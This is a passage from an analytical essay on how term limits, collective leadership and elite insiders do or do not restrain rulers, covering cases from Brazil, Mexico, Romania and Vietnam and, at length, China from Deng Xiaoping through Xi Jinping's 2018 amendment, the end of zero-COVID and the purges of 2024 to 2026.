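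Courts seldom stopped presidents from staying past their term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found only one that did, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term in 2010; Niger's court tried but failed. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts to stay in office.

Popular resistance defeated most of the failed attempts, but insiders may matter more than this suggests. The survey covers democracies as well as autocracies, and it doesn't show how many presidents left on time because they knew their own party or army would not let them stay. Insiders and crowds may also act together. In Burkina Faso, several of the most senior figures in Blaise Compaoré's party resigned in January 2014 over a planned amendment that would have let him run again. Later that year, protesters set fire to parliament to stop it.

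Leaders who succeed in removing term limits seem to gain much more time in office. Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021), in *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, studied 3,409 national leaders from 1875 to 2015 and estimated that removing term limits cut a leader's risk of losing office by over 40%. Leaders who lifted the limits while changing the constitution lasted about ten years, compared with two for those who changed the constitution without lifting them.

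These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Maboudi and colleagues treat the removal of term limits as a fixed characteristic of each leader instead of an event in a particular year. If the army overthrows a president in his second year, he has had little chance to remove a limit, so he counts among those who kept it. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if abolishing term limits did nothing.

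### Who can make the leader comply

Meng argues that an institution restrains a leader only if it shifts power to other people. A defence minister with his own standing among the officers can threaten a ruler who breaks a promise, which is why many autocrats keep that post for themselves. By the same reasoning, collective leadership, in which a small group of senior figures shares major decisions, restrains a leader only as long as the others have something to bargain with.

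Brazil's armed forces ruled from 1964 to 1985 through a succession of generals, each of whom left the presidency on schedule or because of illness. Congress formally elected the president but could only approve the military's single candidate.

The first of these generals, Humberto Castelo Branco, was willing to leave in 1967 but wanted to stop Artur da Costa e Silva from succeeding him. He failed, and Besley and Kudamatsu suggest this was partly because his economic policies were unpopular with officers. Inflation had fallen only moderately, and the industrial southeast was still in recession. Costa e Silva appointed a new finance minister, Delfim Neto, and the economy grew rapidly.

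When President Costa e Silva had a stroke in 1969, the constitution called for Vice-President Pedro Aleixo, a civilian politician, to take over. The military refused to allow it, and senior officers settled on Emílio Garrastazu Médici, a general whom all the services could accept. They broke the constitution's succession rule but kept their own unwritten rule that the armed forces choose the president. Aleixo had a legal claim but no power base, which made him the kind of heir that Meng considers ineffective. Brazil's presidents could not stay in office against the military's wishes because the senior officers, who chose the president, still commanded the troops.

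In Mexico, the restraint came more from patronage. A change of president opened up senior posts across the government, so a president who stayed on would have blocked the careers of everyone waiting for one. An outgoing president also lost the power to fill those posts, which made it hard to keep ruling from behind the scenes. Plutarco Elías Calles, who founded the party in 1929, did dominate several of his successors, until Lázaro Cárdenas, whom he had backed for president, built up his own support and exiled him in 1936.

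Jiang, Xi and Xie, in *In the Shadows of Great Men*, argue that term limits and collective leadership create a real but temporary check. An ageing leader who manages his own succession leaves behind allies who can restrain the next leader. As these allies retire or die, the new leader can replace them with people who owe their careers to him.

Romania shows how collective leadership can fail to bind a ruler. When Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej died of lung cancer in March 1965, the Politburo chose Ceaușescu to lead the party. Challenging a sitting leader was harder. Two Politburo members had openly challenged Gheorghiu-Dej at a Central Committee meeting in 1956, and both lost their seats the next year. Ceaușescu at first shared power with a separate head of state, Chivu Stoica, and with Prime Minister Ion Gheorghe Maurer, but he took Stoica's post in December 1967.

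Maurer and Emil Bodnăraș had played a key part in choosing Ceaușescu. By the mid-1970s Maurer had resigned from the Politburo and Bodnăraș had died, and Besley and Kudamatsu say the party lost control of Ceaușescu around then. He then made his wife the second most powerful person in the party and promoted his son as heir. By the time his industrial programme ran into serious trouble in the late 1970s, the Politburo still existed, but nobody on it could stop him. Each retirement and promotion had looked minor, so the elite that chose him never had one clear moment to object.

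It is now unclear how much of Vietnam's collective leadership will survive. The Communist Party has long divided the posts of general secretary, state president, prime minister and chair of the National Assembly among four people, though not always. Nguyễn Phú Trọng, the general secretary, also became state president in 2018 after the incumbent died, and he held both posts until 2021. That year the party gave him a third consecutive term as general secretary, although its charter allows only two.

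Tô Lâm, a former minister of public security who became general secretary in 2024, has gone further towards making it normal for one person to hold both the party leadership and the state presidency. He became president as well in April 2026. Carcaboso Abrié (2026), in *To Lam es elegido presidente de Vietnam*, compared this step to the concentration of power in China. The previous president, Lương Cường, was a career army officer, so a senior post passed from the army to a man from the police.

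Lâm still held both posts in late November, when he handed retirement papers to Cường and the former prime minister, Phạm Minh Chính, according to VietNamNet's *Top leader presents retirement decisions to senior officials* (2026). Earlier that month he had called for work on comprehensive constitutional amendments, Viet Nam News reported in *Top leader calls for strict enforcement of Constitution, preparation for comprehensive amendments* (2026).

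Lâm can still be removed. The prime minister's post remains separate, the army has its own command, and the Central Committee still elects the general secretary. His position is closer to Ceaușescu's in 1967, when the men who had chosen him were still in the leadership, than to Ceaușescu's a decade later. His appointments to the Politburo, the army and the police over the next few years will probably matter more than the number of titles he holds.

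## How far was power shared in China before Xi Jinping?

From about 1978 until his health failed in the mid-1990s, Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful politician in China, although he never formally headed the Communist Party or the state. Hua Guofeng, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang each headed the party during those years and lost the post early. Besley and Kudamatsu attribute the three men's falls to a selectorate. Whether they are right depends on who could remove whom, which is hard to tell from official titles.

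### The offices and their limits

| Post | What the holder controls | Term limit before 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| General secretary (until 1982, chairman) of the party | The party, which directs the government, courts and army | None |
| Chairman of the Central Military Commission | The armed forces | None |
| State president | Few powers, but represents China abroad | Two consecutive five-year terms, from 1982 |

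On paper, the party's larger bodies elect the smaller, more senior ones. A congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which had 205 full members in 2012. The Central Committee elects the general secretary, a Politburo of about 25 people, and the Politburo's Standing Committee, the most senior body, which usually has five to nine members.

In practice, as Besley and Kudamatsu note, the Politburo picks the Central Committee. The historian Robert Daniels called the similar Soviet arrangement a "circular flow of power", because leaders promote the people who then vote for them. A new general secretary starts out among people who owe their careers to someone else, but if he controls promotions for long enough, the Central Committee will be made up of his own appointees.

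### The rules that followed Mao

Mao ruled until he died in September 1976. Two of the heirs he chose died before him, Liu Shaoqi in prison and Lin Biao in a plane crash while fleeing the country. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, radicals persecuted officials at every level, and the survivors wanted safer, more predictable careers.

In *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, a speech to an enlarged meeting of the Politburo on 18 August 1980, Deng (1980) criticised the over-concentration of power, life tenure and the habit of treating a leader as the head of a family. He blamed Mao's errors less on Mao than on a system that had failed to restrain him. He said that committees should decide major questions by majority, with the party secretary having only one vote, and that "no leading cadre should hold any office indefinitely" (a cadre is a party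 or state official). Like Popper, Deng wanted institutions that guard against bad rulers, but his stated purpose was to strengthen the party's leadership.

The 1982 constitution limited the president, the premier and some other state officials to two consecutive terms. It set no limit for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, a post that Deng had taken the year before and kept until 1989. The party has held its congresses on schedule since 1977, and it gradually introduced retirement ages, extending them to the Politburo in 1997.

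Deng also used the speech to announce that Hua would give up the premiership to Zhao. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022), a study of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, reports that Deng Liqun (no relation), one of the party's leading ideologists, later admitted that the speech was meant to supply a theoretical case for removing Hua. A few months after the speech, Hu Yaobang, according to his son, favoured replacing the single party leader with a group of chairmen who each had one vote. Deng opposed the idea. The rules could outlast the motive behind them, but Deng evidently did not intend them to bind himself.

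### The fall of Hua Guofeng

Hua was Mao's chosen successor. Within a month of Mao's death, he arrested the "Gang of Four", a group of radicals that included Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. He then led the party, the government and the military commission. Deng, whom Mao had purged in 1976, returned to work in July 1977. By June 1981 Hua had lost all three posts.

According to Besley and Kudamatsu, the Politburo transferred power from Hua to Deng because it was unhappy that Hua wanted to continue Mao's policies. They say this happened as Deng's supporters replaced Hua's in the Politburo.

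Torigian rejects this explanation. Hua wanted rapid growth and more foreign trade, as Deng did, and he did more than Deng to support the first special economic zones, where foreign firms could invest on easier terms. Hua's reputation as a dogmatist rests largely on the "two whatevers", a promise in a newspaper editorial of February 1977 to uphold whatever Mao had decided. Torigian finds that its drafters wanted to calm the party while the leadership prepared Deng's return. Frederick Teiwes, in *Hua Guofeng Nianpu, Chronology of Hua Guofeng (1971–1981)*, also dismisses the story of an ideological struggle, a story the party encouraged. Torigian drew on Teiwes's research and on documents Teiwes shared, so the two accounts are not independent.

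If Hua and Deng agreed on policy, Deng must have won for other reasons. One was his standing with the army, in which he had been a senior commander during the civil war. At a celebration of the army's founding in August 1977, the crowd rose to applaud a giant portrait of Deng, although Hua was the country's leader. The party centre issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked the notice. China attacked Vietnam in 1979 on Deng's decision, which showed the rest of the elite that the army obeyed him. Deng and his allies planned a reshuffle of the army's regional commanders that autumn, largely while Hua was travelling in Europe, and it went ahead early in 1980. Four of Hua's allies lost their Politburo seats that February.

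Deng also benefited from changes in who was making the decisions. Hua opened a party conference in November 1978 with an agenda about the economy. Veterans ruined by the Cultural Revolution used the conference to demand justice in old cases and to attack officials who had risen in those years. The Standing Committee lost the initiative to the conference, and the Central Committee then promoted several veterans. Yet Deng settled Hua's removal in private before any formal body discussed it. Torigian counts only two members of the new seven-member Standing Committee of June 1981, Deng and the economic planner Chen Yun, as clearly hostile to Hua. Even Hu Yaobang, who took over as party leader, had opposed the change.

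Torigian concludes that "selectorate" is the wrong word for such an elite, because it implies a fixed group with a recognised right to choose. In China, as in the Soviet Union in 1957, the struggle was partly over which group would decide. The objection is strong if the selectorate means the Politburo, but weaker if it means the broader group of insiders who can depose a leader, since veterans and generals clearly could. Still, the lack of a fixed group weakens accountability. Hua could not have kept his job by satisfying a majority of any particular committee, and good policy would not have protected him.

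The party's hold on power was safe, partly because Hua did not fight. Two sources told Torigian that in June 1980 Marshal Ye Jianying, a senior army veteran, asked Hua whether they should "smash" another Gang of Four, meaning arrest Deng. Hua refused, and later said he had resigned to spare the country another internal struggle. More than half of the party's 38 million members had joined during the Cultural Revolution, and many local officials still looked to him for leadership. In the model, the ruling group's security is a fixed number, but in this case it depended on whether Hua accepted defeat.

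### The falls of Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang

Hu resigned as general secretary in January 1987, and an enlarged Politburo meeting that included party elders accepted his resignation. The elders blamed him for tolerating the student protests of the previous month, and Besley and Kudamatsu add that some Politburo members disliked his economic policies. Besley and Kudamatsu date the resignation a year later, which cannot be right because Zhao was already leading the party at its congress in the autumn of 1987.

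Zhao lost power in May 1989 after he opposed martial law while huge crowds of protesters were occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing. High inflation and allegations about his sons' business dealings had already weakened him. Besley and Kudamatsu write that the Politburo dismissed him. *Authoritarian Resilience* (Nathan 2003) instead gives the decisive role to three elders, Deng, Chen Yun and Li Xiannian. A secret Politburo resolution of 1987 had given them the right to intervene in major decisions, and in 1989 they used it to override the Politburo and install Jiang Zemin, the party secretary of Shanghai. The Central Committee formally replaced Zhao with Jiang in late June, nearly three weeks after the army had killed at least hundreds of people in retaking the capital.

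These two removals are poor evidence that insiders could dismiss China's leader, because the leader was Deng, who had chosen both men and then removed them. The data set Besley and Kudamatsu use to count changes of leader also leaves out Hu Yaobang and Zhao, and lists Hua, Deng, Jiang and Hu Jintao as China's rulers after Mao. They concede that it is hard to tell whether the Politburo disciplined Deng. A ruler may correct an error by replacing a deputy, but he relies on his own judgement, which nobody else corrects.

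The reasons for the removals also fit the model badly. It predicts that insiders will punish a leader who fails to deliver something that benefits everyone. Inflation might count as such a failure, but the immediate charge against both men was that they had been too soft on protesters, and the elders cared about that mainly because it threatened party rule. The explanation for Galtieri's fall fits Zhao's case better, since the elders seem to have thought it more dangerous to keep him than to replace him.

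Besley and Kudamatsu infer from the party's survival in 1989 that s was close to one. That inference is too confident. Nathan recalls that many specialists, himself included, expected the regime to fall. It survived because soldiers fired on the crowds. When Romania's army stopped firing on protesters later that year, the regime there fell. Hu's removal in 1987 had also contributed to the danger, because the public liked him and the protests began as mourning when he died in April 1989.

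### What limited Deng

Deng still had to share decisions on policy. Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, describes a system in which reformers held the top posts and more orthodox veterans controlled much of the party and state apparatus beneath them. As premier, Zhao Ziyang could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, which Chen Yun's allies controlled. Hu Yaobang led the party but did not control its Propaganda Department. Chen had joined the leadership before Deng and often disagreed with him about how fast to reform.

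Chen could therefore slow Deng down, but he lacked the army's support and apparently had no ambition to replace him. China's ruler in the 1980s faced constraints but no credible threat of removal.

It is less clear how much policy mattered in these struggles. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Torigian said that the conflicts of the 1980s were about managing relations with a suspicious top leader whose wishes were hard to guess, rather than about rival programmes. That may explain why Hu and Zhao misjudged Deng, but it fits less well with what happened to Jiang.

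As general secretary, Jiang at first sided with cautious elders and ignored Deng's attempts to revive economic reform in 1991. Deng, who by then held no office, came close to replacing him. In early 1992 Deng toured the south to campaign for reform, the army openly backed him, and Jiang changed course. This is the clearest case in the period of a leader governing differently because he might lose his job, and the dispute was about policy. But the threat depended on the personal influence of Deng, who was 87, and could not last beyond his death.

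### Were the rules becoming institutions?

Nathan, a political scientist, argued in 2003 that China was leaving such arrangements behind. Jiang had served his full time in office, and he was the first leader of the People's Republic who did not choose his own successor. The retired elders and the army had stayed out of the succession, and no faction could force a nominee on the others. In Nathan's view, this balance helped keep the rules in force, since nobody was strong enough to overturn them.

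Joseph Fewsmith, also a political scientist, accepts that power was balanced but does not think the balance was institutionalized. He holds that an institution needs rules that are hard to change and someone independent to enforce them. Fewsmith and Nathan agree on most of the facts in *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited*, a debate published in 2019, but disagree about how to interpret them.

The retirement age is a good test because Fewsmith and Nathan both use it as evidence. In 1997 the Politburo agreed that its members should not start a new term after turning 70. The rule forced out Jiang's rival Qiao Shi, but Jiang, who was 71, received an exemption. In 2002 the cut-off fell to 68, which removed Li Ruihuan, another opponent. Fewsmith concludes that Jiang used the rules against his rivals. Nathan stresses that Jiang had to promise to retire in 2002 in return for his exemption, and that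 he did give up the party leadership that year, at 76. Both can be right, because Jiang supported the rule for selfish reasons and the rule then made it harder for him to stay.

### The handovers of 2002 and 2012

| New leader | Party leadership | Military chair (party commission) | Presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Zemin | June 1989 | November 1989 | March 1993 |
| Hu Jintao | November 2002 | September 2004 | March 2003 |
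| Xi Jinping | November 2012 | November 2012 | March 2013 |

Deng chose Hu Jintao as a future leader a decade in advance, by having him put on the Standing Committee in 1992 at the age of 49. He apparently wanted each leader to choose his successor's successor, so that nobody could install his own heir. When Qiao retired in 1997, he told senior party members that Deng had designated Hu and that the Standing Committee had approved. Fewsmith argues that this disclosure stopped Jiang from escaping the arrangement. The disclosure worked much as a known exit date is supposed to, because everyone could now recognise a breach.

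Deng died in February 1997, but Hu Jintao, his choice to succeed Jiang, still took office more than five years later, reportedly after Jiang had tried to persuade colleagues to let him stay on. This is the best evidence for Nathan's side. Fear of Deng could no longer explain the handover, so either the leaders respected the agreement itself or Jiang's colleagues were strong enough to hold him to it.

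Hu received much less power than his title suggested. Shortly before the 2002 congress, the state news agency announced that two of Jiang's allies, the party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai, would move to the central leadership. The Standing Committee then grew from seven members to nine, and both men joined it. By Fewsmith's count, six of the nine were Jiang's allies. Jiang also remained chairman of the Central Military Commission until September 2004, although Nathan had forecast that he would hand over the post in March 2003 and have no further direct role in politics. The two vice-chairmen Jiang had promoted limited Hu's control of the army long afterwards.

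Jiang broke no written rule by staying, since none covered the military chair. That supports Fewsmith's view that the limits were weakest where power was greatest. Jiang eventually left the post without a purge or a coup, so his colleagues' expectations may have had some effect. But he kept much of his influence. After 2007, people loyal to him ran the party's discipline commission, the police ministry and the commission that oversees the security services, which left Hu with few means of investigating Jiang's followers.

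In 2012 Hu gave up the party and military posts together, and he later gave up the presidency on schedule. Nathan calls this the first full handover of all three. The struggle around the handover was less orderly. Bo Xilai, the party secretary of Chongqing, had campaigned openly for promotion after the party passed him over in favour of Xi. Bo fell from power in 2012, after his police chief exposed the part Bo's wife had played in the murder of a British businessman. Fewsmith regards Bo's dealings with the security chief, Zhou Yongkang, as a failed coup, while Nathan thinks that Bo merely stretched the norms. The case for a coup relies heavily on later accusations of conspiracy by Xi, who had a strong incentive to make them.

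The new Standing Committee shrank back to seven members. At least three came from Jiang's network and only one, Li Keqiang, from Hu's. Jiang was 86 and had left the party leadership ten years earlier, but he still had more say over who came next than Hu, who had left on time.

Sharing power in this way made it easier for leaders to leave office. By custom, the party did not prosecute current or former members of the Standing Committee, so Jiang and Hu could retire without fearing prison. The same custom protected corrupt networks, because each faction's patron could shield his own people. Deng Yuwen, an editor at a newspaper run by the party's training school, wrote in 2012 that China had made no progress in modernising over the previous decade and may have lost ground. His complaint was common inside the party, though it was harsh given that the government had extended health care and the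 economy had grown by about 10% a year.

By 2019 Nathan himself accepted that collective leadership had never been an institution. He wrote that it had existed because Deng, Jiang and Hu each had to deal with other powerful figures, and that many in the party disliked the resulting indecision. Fewsmith thinks this sense of paralysis helped persuade the elite to accept a stronger leader in Xi. If so, the insiders who might have restrained Xi at first had some reason not to.

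## What did China's abolition of presidential term limits in 2018 change?

When Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, only one written rule limited how long he could hold any of his three posts. The constitution allowed a president two consecutive terms, so Xi would have to give up the presidency in March 2023. On 25 February 2018 the party announced that it wanted to delete the rule. The National People's Congress, a legislature of nearly 3,000 delegates whom the party selects, approved the change on 11 March. The vote was 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions and one invalid ballot, as Bodeen (2018) reported in *China makes historic move to allow Xi to rule indefinitely*.

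The amendment removed the term limit on the president and vice-president from Article 79. A term still lasts five years, and the congress still elects the president. The premier and the head of the legislature kept their two-term limits, and the same package of amendments set one for the director of a new anti-corruption agency. In *Only Socialism Can Save China; Only Xi Jinping Can Save Socialism*, the China scholar Alice Miller infers from this selective removal that the purpose was to let Xi stay president beyond 2023.

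Miller also describes the preparation, most of which took place out of public view. The Politburo appointed a drafting group at an unpublicised meeting in September 2017. The party then collected 2,639 suggestions for amending the constitution, and the Central Committee approved the proposed amendments in January, five weeks before the public learned that the term limit would be removed. Like most of the presidents whom Versteeg and colleagues studied, Xi followed the legal procedure. He removed the limit five years before it would have forced him to step down, so he never had to break it.

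Officials said they were only bringing the presidency into line with the party and military posts, which had no limits. The party's propaganda department, writing under a pen name in the *People's Daily*, argued that having one person in all three posts kept the leadership stable. It denied that the change meant life tenure or an end to the retirement system for officials. Meanwhile, censors deleted social media posts containing phrases such as "I disagree".

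### A ceremonial post with a public deadline

The legal effect was small, because the president has few powers and Xi could have led the party and the army for life without any amendment. *China: Back to the Future* (2018), a ChinaFile essay, calls the change one of the less consequential steps in Xi's centralisation of power. By then he had taken operational command of the armed forces from the uniformed vice-chairmen of the military commission and put 14 of his closest followers in the 25-member Politburo. He also held corruption files on the families of retired leaders who might have restrained him.

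*Debunking three myths about the end of presidential term limits in China*, an article from the German research institute MERICS, defends the official reason for the change, which was that the presidency had a two-term limit while the posts of party leader and military chair did not. When Jiang Zemin gave up the presidency in 2003 but kept the military chair, China had two centres of authority, and the article links this split to the indecision of the Hu Jintao years. It adds that Deng had arranged for one man to hold all three posts after the crisis of 1989. The article describes the inconsistency fairly, but the party could also have removed it by limiting the other two posts to two terms.

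The limit mattered more as a deadline. March 2023 was the only date on which Xi had to give up a post, and everybody knew it. He could have handed the presidency to a colleague, who would have had little power but would have met foreign leaders and become an obvious person for dissatisfied officials to rally around. The amendment removed both the deadline and this potential rival.

Officials who had doubts could also see from the votes that nobody else was going to voice theirs. Days after the amendment passed, the congress re-elected Xi as president by 2,970 votes to none. In The Diplomat's *Carl Minzner on China's Post-Reform Era* (2018), the legal scholar Carl Minzner said that many senior party members were probably very uncomfortable with the breakdown of the old norms, but that the result was a carefully managed signal that debate was over.

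### A mandate or a return to personal rule?

Miller thinks outsiders overstated the amendment's importance. In her account, the party elite gave Xi unusual authority in 2012 because policy had stalled under Hu, and gave him more in 2018. She says his tenure was tied to carrying out a programme with goals for 2021 and 2049. On this reading, Xi still answered to the party elite, which had extended his time in office.

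The political scientist Susan Shirk thinks the contract has ended. Before the 2017 party congress, she warned in *Xi Jinping's U-turn to Personalistic Rule* that China might return to the kind of rule it had under Mao. Her article *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) treats regular, peaceful succession as the centrepiece of the system that Deng and his colleagues built. The lack of a successor therefore mattered more to her than the powers of the presidency. The 2017 congress had promoted nobody with the age and rank to follow Xi in 2022, and the amendment five months later confirmed that this was deliberate. In Alvin So's summary of her view, Xi had revealed that he wanted to rule until he died or was too old to continue.

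William Hurst (2018), in *The Abolition of the Two-term Limit*, explains why Xi's colleagues did not ask for anything in return for ending the limit. Xi had purged some of them on corruption charges, and in October 2017 he eased five of the seven Standing Committee members into retirement, which left almost nobody who could bargain. In Hurst's view, Xi gave up only the chance to share the blame, since he alone would now have to answer for a slowing economy or a crisis abroad.

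Miller's and Shirk's readings imply different outcomes if Xi failed. If his authority was a conditional mandate, colleagues could withdraw it, or at least refuse to renew it. The party congress of October 2022 was their first opportunity. By then the property market was in crisis and much of the country was under pandemic restrictions, yet the congress gave Xi a third term as party leader. He was 69, a year past the unwritten retirement age. The party also made an exception for General Zhang Youxia, who was 72, while Premier Li Keqiang left the leadership at 67, although he was young enough to stay. The legislature gave Xi a third term as president the following March.

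Events have so far supported Shirk on who controls whom. Miller was right that the amendment itself changed little, because the post that mattered in 2022, party general secretary, had never had a written term limit. But there is no public sign that anyone tried to enforce the conditions Miller describes.

### The purges of 2024 to 2026

Xi had been removing rivals and their followers since 2012, but after the 2022 congress he increasingly removed people he had promoted himself. In November 2024 the defence ministry suspended Admiral Miao Hua, who was responsible for political work and organisation in the armed forces, including keeping the army loyal. According to ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping's Purges Have Escalated. Here's Why They Are Unlikely to Stop* (2025), Miao was the third person with that responsibility whom Xi had purged.

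Four of the 24 Politburo members who took office in 2022 have since fallen. *Another Politburo member goes down* (Bishop, 2026) lists them as He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, the two vice-chairmen of the military commission; Ma Xingrui, who had run the Xinjiang region; and Chen Jining, who ran Shanghai.

The Central Committee held its fifth plenum, or full meeting, from 26 to 29 October 2026. It confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, including Ma and a former head of the party's international department, Loo (2026) reported in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. Attendance was 279 (162 full members and 117 non-voting alternates), the lowest for decades and 36 fewer than the previous year. Chen Gang, a political scientist in Singapore, told Loo that the party had expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members since 2022, which has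 no precedent in the reform era.

Of the seven men appointed to the military commission in 2022, only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin were still active. Zhang Shengmin had spent most of his career as a political officer and had headed the armed forces' anti-corruption body since 2017. The plenum promoted him to the Politburo.

Xi holds the post-Mao record for dismissals, partly because he has ruled for so long. The former American diplomat David Cowhig (2026) makes this point in *2026*, a post on his translation blog, but finds the numbers high even within a single five-year term.

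On 24 November, less than four weeks after the plenum, the party announced that it was investigating Chen Jining for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws", but gave no details. Chen had been a strong candidate for the Standing Committee in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026). His post, which Xi held briefly in 2007, has often led to a seat on the committee. Most observers expect the next party congress, due in the second half of 2027, to give Xi a fourth term, which would last until he is 79.

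### Who corrects the leader?

The party has its own theory of how it corrects its mistakes. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) states that the party has found two ways to escape the cycle in which regimes rise and fall. One is the people's oversight of the government, and the other is its own "self-reform", which in practice means investigating and disciplining party members.

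Self-reform can remove a corrupt mayor or a general who sells promotions, but it doesn't provide for mistakes by the person who directs it. At the plenum, Xi reported on the Politburo's work to the Central Committee, which formally elects the general secretary, and the members unanimously approved. In principle, insiders could use a regular, lawful meeting like this to judge a leader without having to plot, but Xi has just shown that he can expel the members who would judge him.

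A ruler can still change a failed policy himself, as Franco did in Spain in the 1950s. China's clearest recent example is the end of zero-COVID, the policy of stamping out every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. The policy kept deaths very low for two years, but it became far harder to sustain once the much faster-spreading Omicron variant reached China in the winter of 2021–22. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months of spring 2022 in lockdown.

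| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The party congress gives Xi a third term |
| 10 November 2022 | Party leaders decide on a first set of 20 measures to loosen controls |
| Late November 2022 | Protests against lockdowns break out in several cities |
| 7 December 2022 | The government issues ten more measures, which end most restrictions |
| Late January 2023 | The chief epidemiologist of China's disease control agency estimates that 80% of the population has been infected |

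The protests were the most visible pressure for change. According to Patricia Thornton, they brought together urban workers who had lost income, students and middle-class residents who were tired of lockdowns, and young Chinese abroad who spread the news online. In South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, the former party editor who had criticised the Hu years, called the protests a major factor in speeding up the decision. But the protests cannot have started the change, because the first 20 measures came about two weeks earlier. The official account of the 10 November meeting, which The Spectator examined, credits the leadership with starting it. That account is self-serving, but the government published the measures the next day, so the order of events is not in doubt. However, the November measures kept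 the goal of zero cases, which the government abandoned only after the protests.

Local officials may have ended zero-COVID faster than Beijing wanted. According to ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID*, they took the central government's signals to mean it had decided to end the policy quickly, and they rushed to reopen because they feared being left behind. Cases then rose so fast that Beijing had to accept the result.

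In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei puts more weight on the economic cost and on growing evidence that the controls no longer worked. He adds that the leadership had much less political reason to keep the policy once the party congress was over. He also blames the congress for the lack of preparation, because staging it successfully had taken priority over everything else.

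There is no public evidence that anyone in the leadership forced Xi to change course, but the Politburo meets in secret, so a private warning from a colleague might never become known. Still, it would have been a bad time to threaten him, because the congress had just filled the Standing Committee with his allies. One of them, Li Qiang, had been in charge of Shanghai during its lockdown, the policy's most unpopular episode, yet he became the party's second-ranking leader in October and premier in March.

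China changed course about a year later than Australia and New Zealand, which had also tried to keep the virus out but gave up in late 2021, after vaccinating most adults. Vietnam, another communist state, gave up at about the same time. Several people shared the top posts there, which may have made it easier to change policy, but Vietnam's controls had already failed against an earlier variant and left it little choice. China had a good reason to wait, because many of its oldest citizens were not fully vaccinated and its hospitals had few intensive care beds. The stronger criticism is that it did not use the extra year to prepare, and then reopened at the start of winter.

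If Xi was sure of his third term, the delay until after the congress shows that a leader whom nobody could remove was free to put a political event ahead of public health. If he was not sure, he may have delayed because admitting failure before the congress would have given his colleagues a reason to reject him. Besley and Kudamatsu's model leaves out this second possibility because its leaders cannot hide a failure by refusing to admit it.

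Either way, China abandoned its most costly policy under a leader who faced no visible threat of removal. The government also eased its campaign against large internet companies in 2023, and in September 2024 it moved towards stimulating the economy after resisting calls to do so.

Zero-COVID's failure, though, was unusually easy to notice. Infections rose in every province regardless of what officials reported, and the damage to the economy and local budgets was plain. Flaws in a military plan, for example, are harder to detect because only a war would test it. Zhang Youxia was one of the few senior Chinese officers with combat experience. Since his removal, the only other active member of the military commission who could warn Xi that a plan is unsound has a background in political work and discipline rather than command. Weeks found that leaders whom domestic elites cannot remove lose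 a larger share of the wars they enter.

Outside analysts disagreed about how much the reversal had damaged Xi. ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023) argued against the view that he was losing his grip, because his gains at the congress had left him strong enough to survive policy errors. His later purges suggest that this was right. After the reversal, the government played down the danger of the virus and stressed each person's responsibility for their own health. *China's Pandemic Shift*, from the Swedish research institute ISDP, interprets this partly as an attempt to dilute responsibility. Hurst had expected the blame for failures to fall on Xi alone, but a leader who controls the press can avoid much of it.

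### Officials who wait for instructions

A leader who corrects errors himself depends on officials to report problems and try out solutions. Many of China's economic reforms after 1978 began as local experiments, which the central government copied if they worked. Several analysts told Loo that officials are now less willing to take such risks.

Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich said that officials face punishment both for making mistakes and for failing to act. They protect themselves by doing work visible to their superiors, such as documenting everything, chasing rankings and reporting the numbers their superiors want. The party calls this "formalism" and disciplines officials for it, which Mittelstaedt thinks produces more formalism. Shengyu Wang, a researcher at the Asia Society, said that Beijing wants innovation, which requires trial and error, but investigators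 review officials' past decisions and can make any misstep "personally ruinous".

Xi has noticed the problem, and in January 2026 he attacked "two-faced" officials who praise the centre's orders and then ignore them. His remedy was more supervision. The October plenum concentrated on discipline and loyalty instead of the customary economic planning, and told officials to expect tighter oversight and more detailed performance reviews, according to The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026). If Mittelstaedt is right, the extra supervision will make officials' reports less reliable.

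These are expert judgements, and nobody Loo quotes measures how much initiative officials took before and after the purges. Officials were evading orders long before 2022. The 2018 ChinaFile essay reported that Xi had made substantial progress on only two of his ten economic reform goals in five years, and that heavy industry and indebted local governments had found ways to delay the rest. Some of the passivity that analysts describe may be resistance to unwelcome policies rather than fear.

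When China reopened after its Covid lockdowns in 2022, local officials moved faster than Beijing had asked, but they were guessing what it wanted and trying not to be the last to comply. The same incentive had earlier led many of them to impose stricter lockdowns than the rules required. Officials who act this way will speed up whatever they believe the leader has decided, and they are unlikely to tell him that he is wrong.

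### Do the purges show strength or fear?

Some observers read the purges as a sign that Xi is insecure, since a ruler who trusted his colleagues would not need to keep removing them, especially those he had chosen himself. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, quoted in The Week, saw a contradiction between the extraordinary concentration of power and Xi's struggle to win genuine loyalty. When China announced the removal of two top generals in September 2026, it accused them of disloyalty as well as corruption (Ruberry 2026, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*).

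A leader can feel insecure and still be very hard to remove. Stalin, for example, kept arresting close associates long after anyone could have challenged him. An insecure ruler might also make concessions, as Jiang did in 1992 when he feared that Deng would replace him. But Xi has shared no power and named no rival to a senior post, and the Central Committee has endorsed every expulsion he put to it.

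Purges do change what insiders stand to gain from removing a leader. In an earlier example, an insider with a place worth 25 and a gain of 5 from better policy would back a removal only if f, the chance of keeping that place under the next leader, was above 0.8. But the example assumed that the place was safe under the present leader. If he purges each insider with probability h, the insider gains from a removal when

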